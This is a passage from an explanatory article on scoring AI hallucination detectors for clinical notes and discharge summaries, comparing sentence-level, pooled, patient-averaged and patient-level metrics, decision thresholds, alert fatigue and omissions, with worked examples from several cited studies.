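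| Per 100 contradictions | Caught | False alarms, test mix | False alarms at 1.47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 91 | 28 | 1,248 |
| Original | 75 | 11 | 513 |
| Difference | 16 | 16 | 735 |

On the test mix, the curated model catches 16 more contradictions and raises 16 more false alarms. Almost anyone would accept that trade when the errors concern a patient's medication or diagnosis. At a prevalence of 1.47%, catching the same 16 contradictions would mean about 735 extra false alarms, or 46 for each contradiction.

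At 22 sentences per summary, 100 contradictions would be spread over about 310 summaries. Switching from the original model to the curated one would add two to three false alarms per summary and catch one more contradiction in every 19 summaries. If 44% of those contradictions were serious, the share of major errors among the hallucinations Asgari and colleagues found, the switch would add about 104 false alarms for each additional serious error caught.

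The original model catches 75 of the 91 contradictions that the curated model catches, with about 7 false alarms per catch. The curated model catches the other 16 too, but each one adds 46 false alarms. A hospital willing to accept 20 false alarms per catch should therefore choose the original model, even though the curated model averages only about 14. The curated model has the higher net benefit only if k is above 46.

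That figure depends on the unreported share of contradictions in the test. If it was 20%, each extra catch would bring about 17 false alarms, and if it was 10%, about 8. In either case, the hospital that accepts 20 false alarms per extra catch would choose the curated model. The 1.47% is also a rate for all hallucinations, so contradictions may be rarer and each extra catch may bring even more false alarms.

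Lin and colleagues' tests on real peer reviews show the same pattern without any such assumption. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found three more of the hallucinated reviews than Claude Opus 4.7 did, but raised about 83 extra false alarms for each one. Lin and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned model as a first screen and letting a person or a stronger model decide. This can remove most of the false alarms, but the extra recall is lost if the stronger model misses those three hallucinated reviews.

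### Alert fatigue

Net benefit weights every false alarm equally, but the hundredth may do more harm than the first, because doctors who see too many false warnings can start to ignore real ones. Ye and colleagues cite this effect, known as alert fatigue, as a reason to value precision, but they report no data on how doctors respond to CuraView's flags.

By a rough calculation, at 1.47% prevalence and with a test mix of 40%, the curated model would raise about four false alarms per summary and the original about 1.7. If doctors properly checked 95% of the original model's flags but only 75% of the curated model's, they would catch 71 of every 100 contradictions with the original and 68 with the curated one. The curated model's advantage in recall disappears once doctors check its flags about 18% less often than the original's.

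These percentages are invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own. In a trial, it could record how often doctors open a flag, how long they spend on it and whether they correct the sentence. Planting a few known errors in test summaries would show whether doctors become less attentive over the weeks. The share of hallucinations that doctors correct is a better guide to safety than the detector's recall alone.

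### Asking clinicians for the threshold

Clinicians have to judge how serious a miss is, because that is a medical question. A practical way to get their judgement is to ask how many false flags they would be willing to check to catch one real error. An answer of 19 corresponds to a threshold of 5%, and an answer of 9 corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

Clinicians won't all agree on a threshold. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false positives per true positive. An evaluator can calculate each detector's net benefit over the whole range. If one detector has the highest net benefit throughout, the clinicians can choose it without agreeing on a threshold. If the best detector changes at some point in the range, they have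 to decide whether their threshold should be above or below that point.

The threshold can also differ by type of error. Doctors might accept 50 false alarms to catch a wrong dose of a blood thinner, which means a threshold of about 2%, but only 4 to catch a wrong admission date, which means 20%. A single threshold would flag too few sentences about doses or too many about dates.

A fixed recall target, such as catching at least 90% of hallucinations, is a poor substitute for this discussion. Van Calster and colleagues criticize such targets because the threshold they require varies with prevalence and with how well the model separates the classes. One detector might reach 90% recall with one false alarm per summary, while another might produce ten.

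Prompted detectors that answer only yes or no have no threshold to adjust. An evaluator can instead ask the model for a probability, or run it several times and flag a sentence if a large enough share of the runs flag it. Either score needs calibrating on labelled sentences before the evaluator applies the cost rule, because a model that answers "90%" may be right far less than 90% of the time.

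## Moving from sentences to patients

Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, its detector flags individual sentences, but doctors sign and send whole discharge summaries. Assuming one summary per patient, there are three common ways to combine the results from several patients.

For pooled F1, which many papers call micro-averaged F1, the evaluator combines the sentences of all patients and computes F1 once. For patient-averaged F1, or macro-averaged F1, the evaluator computes F1 separately for each patient and takes the mean. A patient-level verdict is a single yes or no for each patient. The detector's answer is usually yes if it flags any sentence, and the gold label is yes if any sentence is hallucinated. The evaluator then computes precision, recall and F1 over patients instead of sentences.

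### Ten patients and two detectors

Suppose ten patients, A to J, each have a 20-sentence summary. Patient A's summary contains 6 hallucinated sentences, those of B to E contain 1 each, and those of F to J contain none. Detector X flags all 6 hallucinated sentences in A and nothing else. Detector Y flags 1 of the 6 in A, 2 sentences in A that are not hallucinated, and the 1 hallucinated sentence in each of B to E.

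| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 6 | 5 |
| False flags | 0 | 2 |
| Missed hallucinations | 4 | 5 |
| Pooled F1 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 10/17 = 0.59 |
| Patient-averaged F1, A to E | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| F1 of patient-level verdicts | 0.33 | 1.00 |

X has the higher pooled F1 because 6 of the 10 hallucinations are in one summary, A. Its F1 is 1.00 for A and 0 for each of B to E, an average of 0.20. Y's F1 is only 0.22 for A but 1.00 for each of the other four. On patient-level verdicts, X finds one of the five affected patients and Y finds all five.

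Pooled F1 is the right score if six errors in one summary are six times as bad as one, but they may not be. If A's summary repeats a wrong diagnosis six times, a doctor who notices it once will probably correct all six, while the four patients whose errors X missed go home with them uncorrected.

Medical imaging has the same problem when one patient contributes many images. In an example from *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), the average score over all images is 0.8, but only because the algorithm does well on the patient with the most images. Averaging each patient's scores first shows that the other patients' scores are much lower. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) advises researchers to account for the hierarchy in their data, such as images grouped by patient, when they combine scores.

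### Patients with no hallucination

The averages of 0.20 and 0.84 leave out patients F to J. Their summaries contain no hallucinations, so recall is 0/0. Neither detector flags anything in those summaries, so precision and F1 are 0/0 too. An evaluator has to choose a rule for such patients.

| Rule for patients F to J | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Score them 1, since flagging nothing was correct | 0.60 | 0.92 |
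| Score them 0, as some software does | 0.10 | 0.42 |

In ordinary notes, this rule can determine most of the score. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and they are scattered at random, about 72% of 22-sentence summaries contain none. A detector that never flags anything would then have a patient-averaged F1 of about 0.72 under the second rule and 0 under the other two.

But leaving these patients out means that their false alarms no longer count. Suppose Y also flags one sound sentence in each of F to J. Its average over A to E is still 0.84, but its pooled F1 falls to 0.45 and its patient-level F1 to 0.67. Software that skips a patient only when F1 is undefined would give an average of 0.42, because F1 for each of F to J is now 0 instead of 0/0 and is therefore included. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) recommends that authors report both how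 they averaged and how they handled missing values.

Reporting two numbers is clearer: average recall over the patients with hallucinations, and false flags per patient among those without. *OptArgus* makes a similar separation for optimization models. It measures false alarms on 484 error-free examples and uses a separate set with planted errors to test whether the detector finds the right error.

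### The order of averaging

Even when no score is undefined, the order of the arithmetic matters. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, examined this for cross-validation, in which researchers split a dataset into folds and test a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. In one example, 15 of 1,504 items were positive. Over four folds, the classifier correctly flagged 14 of them, missed 1 and wrongly flagged 19 negative items.

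| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Add up the counts, then compute F1 | 58% |
| Compute F1 for each fold, then average | 69% |
| Average precision and recall over the folds, then compute F1 | 73% |

Eighteen of the 19 false flags were in two of the folds. Pooling counts each false flag equally, while averaging F1 across folds lets the two good folds, with scores of 100% and 89%, offset the bad ones.

In a second example, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold. The average F1 was 67% if that fold scored 0 and 89% if the software skipped it. Pooling the counts gave 77%. Forman and Scholz then simulated cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Pooling was almost unbiased. When positives were rare, scoring undefined folds as 0 made the average too low, and skipping them made it too high. They therefore recommend pooling.

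Their recommendation doesn't settle the question for patients. Folds are random slices of one dataset, so differences between them are noise around a single true F1. Patients differ from one another, so an average over patients measures something other than pooled F1. But small groups are a worse problem for patients, because most summaries have no hallucinations or only one, while the folds in these examples had three or four positives each. A patient with one hallucination has an F1 of 0 if the detector misses it, 1 if it flags only that sentence, and 0.67 if it also flags one sound sentence.

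The area under the ROC curve can also be averaged over groups or computed once from all the scores. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, the average over four folds was 92%, but the area was 80% when they sorted all the scores into one list, because the folds' scores were on different scales. They recommend the average for researchers who only care about ranking. A hospital that applies one threshold to every patient should use the single list. If a detector gives higher scores to every sentence from a patient with a long record, a single threshold will work badly, and an average over patients would not show this.

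### How false flags add up over a note

A false positive rate that sounds low for sentences can be very high for patients. If a detector flags a share f of sound sentences, each sound sentence has a probability of 1 − f of escaping a flag. A sound note with n sentences escapes only if all n do, so the probability that it gets at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues labelled average 29 sentences. The table includes the 12.9% rate estimated earlier for CuraView's curated model, which assumes that 40% of its test sentences were hallucinated.

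| False positive rate per sentence | False flags per sound note | Sound notes with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 25% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 77% |
| 12.9% | 3.7 | 98% |

At a false positive rate of 12.9% per sentence, the detector flags nearly every patient, so a patient-level verdict is useless. To flag no more than 10% of hallucination-free notes, it would need a rate of about 0.36% per sentence.

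The formula assumes that false flags within a note are independent of each other. If they cluster, the same number of flags affects fewer notes. For example, a false-flag rate of 5% per sentence produces 145 false flags in 100 sound notes of 29 sentences each. Independent flags would affect about 77 notes, but flags that always came five to a note would affect only 29. An evaluator should therefore count flagged notes directly and use the formula only for planning.

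False positives can be extremely clustered. Mahajan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Deep Learning-Based (3D U-Net Model) Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection Tool*, used 491 CT scans to test a program that detects lung nodules, which are small growths. It found 90% of the nodules, with 0.3 false positives per scan, or about 147 in all. If these had been scattered at random, about 23 of the 90 scans without nodules would have had at least one. None did, so every false positive was in a scan that also had a real nodule. The equivalent for hallucinations would be a detector whose false flags all fall in summaries that need correcting anyway.

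Counting on this would be unwise. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* reports a commercial program with nearly the same sensitivity, 89.2%, but 5.28 false positives per scan. If those false positives were scattered at random across scans, only about one nodule-free scan in 200 would have none.

One remedy is to give a patient-level verdict of yes only when the detector flags at least two sentences. With a false positive rate of 1% per sentence, this reduces the share of sound 29-sentence notes that get a yes from 25% to 3%. But many affected notes have only one hallucination. If the detector's recall is 80%, the share of such notes that get a yes falls from 85% to 20%, and each of those has at least one false flag.

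### RadFlag's count of flagged sentences

A count rule works better when notes contain several errors each. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) applied one to chest X-ray reports written by MedVersa, a model that describes medical images. MedVersa wrote each report once, then ten more times with a setting that made its output more varied. GPT-4 counted how many of the ten extra reports supported each sentence of the first one, and RadFlag flagged sentences that fewer than six supported. *RadFlag* is also the source of the 40% hallucination rate that Ye and colleagues cite.

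At the sentence level, RadFlag had a precision of 73% and a recall of 28%. Zhang and colleagues then flagged whole reports that contained at least two, three or four flagged sentences.

| Flagged sentences required | Reports flagged | Hallucinations per flagged report | Reports accepted | Hallucinations per accepted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 4.2 | 151 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 24 | 5.4 | 184 | 2.1 |
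| 4 | 11 | 7.8 | 197 | 2.2 |

The rule clearly separates worse reports from better ones, although RadFlag misses 72% of the hallucinated sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could withhold the flagged reports. But the accepted reports aren't safe to send unread. Even with the strictest rule, they contain about 55% of all the hallucinations, because so many reports are accepted. Nearly every flagged report contained at least one hallucination, but this is a weak result because the average report contains 2.5.

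The difference was smaller for a second model, RaDialog, which produced 3.6 hallucinations per flagged report and 2.7 per accepted one. GPT-4 also supplied the gold labels by comparing each sentence with a radiologist's report. Its labels matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sampled sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 for both purposes may have inflated the results.

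### The right patient for the wrong sentence

A patient-level verdict can be correct by accident. Suppose a summary contains an invented penicillin allergy, and the detector misses it but flags a correct sentence about pneumonia. The verdict and the gold label are both positive, so the patient counts as a true positive. The doctor checks the sentence about pneumonia, finds nothing wrong, and signs the summary with the false allergy still in it.

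A detector can flag a note that contains a hallucination without flagging the hallucinated sentence. This happens often when the false positive rate is high. For example, a detector that flags 5% of sentences at random would flag 77% of 29-sentence notes with one hallucination, but it would flag the hallucinated sentence in only 5% of them. Its patient-level recall of 77% is meaningless on its own, because it would also flag 77% of 29-sentence notes without hallucinations.

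A stricter rule counts a patient as caught only if at least one of the flagged sentences is hallucinated. *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm* applies such a rule to a program that looks for a brain malformation on scans, and counts a patient as detected only if at least one marked area overlaps the real lesion. But the study counts a patient as a false negative only if the program marks nothing, so a patient with marks only in the wrong places is in neither group. For hallucinations, the evaluator should count a patient as missed if the patient has hallucinated sentences but only other sentences are flagged.

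Yu and colleagues report scores for whole answers and for marked text on the same data. Their detector, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims, checks each one against the source and flags the whole answer if any claim fails. These are its results on RAGTruth-Enhance, their re-annotated version of RAGTruth:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
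| Hallucinated spans | 0.399 | 0.586 | 0.475 |

Part of this difference arises because RT4CHART often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. Yu and colleagues score spans by overlapping characters, so the extra correct words lower its precision.

The answer-level score is also less impressive than it looks. If about 1,670 of the 2,675 answers are hallucinated, as estimated earlier, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.77. RT4CHART's precision and recall then imply that it flagged about 43% of the sound answers. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a stronger language model, GLM-4.7, recall rose to 0.992 but precision fell to 0.663, which implies that RT4CHART flagged about 84% of the sound answers. When one failed claim is enough to flag an answer, a stricter judge can easily flag almost every answer.

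A system can detect that an answer contains a hallucination without locating it accurately. Yu and colleagues tested a simpler version of their system, in which GPT-4o mini marked the hallucinated spans directly, without splitting the answer into claims. On RAGTruth++, a smaller re-annotated set, the simpler version had an answer-level F1 of 0.727, close to the full system's 0.776, but its span-level F1 was only 0.081, compared with 0.404. A doctor using the simpler version would often know that an answer contained an error but would rarely know which part was wrong.

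### Lesions and patients in medical imaging

Radiologists have long measured accuracy both per lesion and per patient, and the two results can differ widely. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, had three readers look for tumours that had spread to the brain. Of the 47 patients, 21 had such tumours, 117 in total. The table gives the readers' results on the sharper of two kinds of image.

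| | Tumours found | Affected patients found | Unaffected patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 79% | 100% | 82% |
| Reader 2 | 91% | 100% | 82% |
| Reader 3 | 69% | 95% | 85% |

Reader 3 missed 36 tumours but only one patient. A reader needs to find only one tumour to identify a patient, so a patient with many tumours is less likely to be missed. If a reader finds each tumour with probability R, independently of the others, the probability of identifying a patient with k tumours is 1 − (1 − R)^k. When R is 0.69, that probability is 69% for one tumour and 97% for three.

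The per-tumour figures depend heavily on a few patients. Four of the 21 affected patients had 66 of the 117 tumours, much as patient A had most of the hallucinations in the earlier example. A reader who did badly on those four patients would have a poor per-tumour score but might still identify every affected patient.

Both levels matter because they inform different decisions. Asari and colleagues note that whether a patient has any brain metastases strongly affects the prognosis, and that doctors need an accurate count to decide whether a patient is eligible for precisely targeted radiotherapy. A discharge summary is closer to the radiotherapy case, because finding one wrong dose doesn't correct the others.

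### Errors that leave no sentence to flag

A detector that checks the sentences of a summary can't find what the summary leaves out. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the summary doesn't mention it, every sentence may still be faithful and the detector's F1 may be perfect.

Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians read the transcripts and mark each clinically relevant sentence that was missing from the consultation note. These omissions were far more common than hallucinations.

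| | Total | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in the notes | 191 | 84 |
| Omitted sentences from the transcripts | 1,712 | 286 |

A perfect hallucination detector would have missed 77% of the major errors, because they were omissions. The usual percentages, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, understate how many more omissions there were, because the first is a share of note sentences and the second is a share of transcript sentences, which are much more numerous.

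A change that reduces omissions can increase hallucinations. When Asgari and colleagues added style instructions to their first prompt, omissions fell but hallucinations, mostly minor ones, rose slightly. An evaluator who counted only hallucinations would have preferred the old prompt. Deleting flagged sentences can also create omissions, since correct sentences that were wrongly flagged are deleted too. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the sentences RadFlag had flagged, the reports' overall quality scores barely changed, partly for this reason.

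Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, counted all errors per summary. Physicians reviewed two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one by GPT-4 Turbo and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which.

| Per summary | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
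| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Williams and colleagues define hallucinations narrowly, so the comparison should also include the errors they label inaccuracies. Together, hallucinations and inaccuracies average 1.16 per model summary and 0.96 per physician summary. A sentence-level detector could therefore find at most about 40% of the model's errors. Omissions account for most of the difference in errors between the model and the physicians.

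The reviewers also rated potential harm from 0 to 7. Single errors were about equally harmful on average, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians, but the model's whole summaries scored 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Williams and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had rated only single errors. Ye and colleagues take the study as evidence that errors per document measure risk better than a sentence-level rate.

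### Matching the level to the decision

A doctor who edits every draft before signing it needs flags on individual sentences. The most useful scores are therefore sentence-level recall, preferably by type of error, and the number of false flags per summary. A patient-level verdict adds little, since the doctor will read the summary anyway. Even when results for whole documents are strong, it makes sense to check sentences first and then combine the results, rather than judge the whole text at once. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compared automatic measures with clinicians' labels on 29 summaries. Most measures agreed best with the clinicians when used to check one sentence at a time against a few relevant sentences from the record.

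A hospital that wants to release some notes without a full review needs patient-level results, especially the share of unflagged notes that still contain an error. Suppose each note has 29 sentences, 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. If hallucinations and flags are independent from one sentence to the next, about 35% of all notes contain a hallucination. The detector leaves 53% of notes unflagged, and about 8% of those still contain a hallucination. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. With CuraView's recall of 0.835 and false positive rate of 12.9%, only about 1% of notes would be unflagged, so the hospital would save almost no reviewing work.

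The 8% also excludes omissions, so someone still has to judge complete notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* did this with 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians', and 3.1% of the model's were rejected outright. The model's and physicians' summaries had the same median score for correctness, but the model's scored lower for completeness.

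Someone choosing between models that write notes should compare errors per note, including omissions, and the share of notes with at least one major error. The average rate and the share of affected notes can give quite different impressions. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, evaluated a system that turns nurses' speech into notes. On average, 2.51% of a note's content was hallucinated, but 7.95% of the 327 notes contained a hallucination. In the affected notes, almost a third of the content was hallucinated on average. When the same language model worked from human transcripts instead of automatic ones, the average rate was 2.35%, but 28 notes were affected instead of 26. These differences are too small to choose between the two types of transcript, but which one ranks better depends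 on the measure used.

Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the notes. Clinicians should label at least a sample when the aim is to choose between models, because a detector's mistakes can favour one model's writing style. They should use the same patients for every model, as when comparing detectors.
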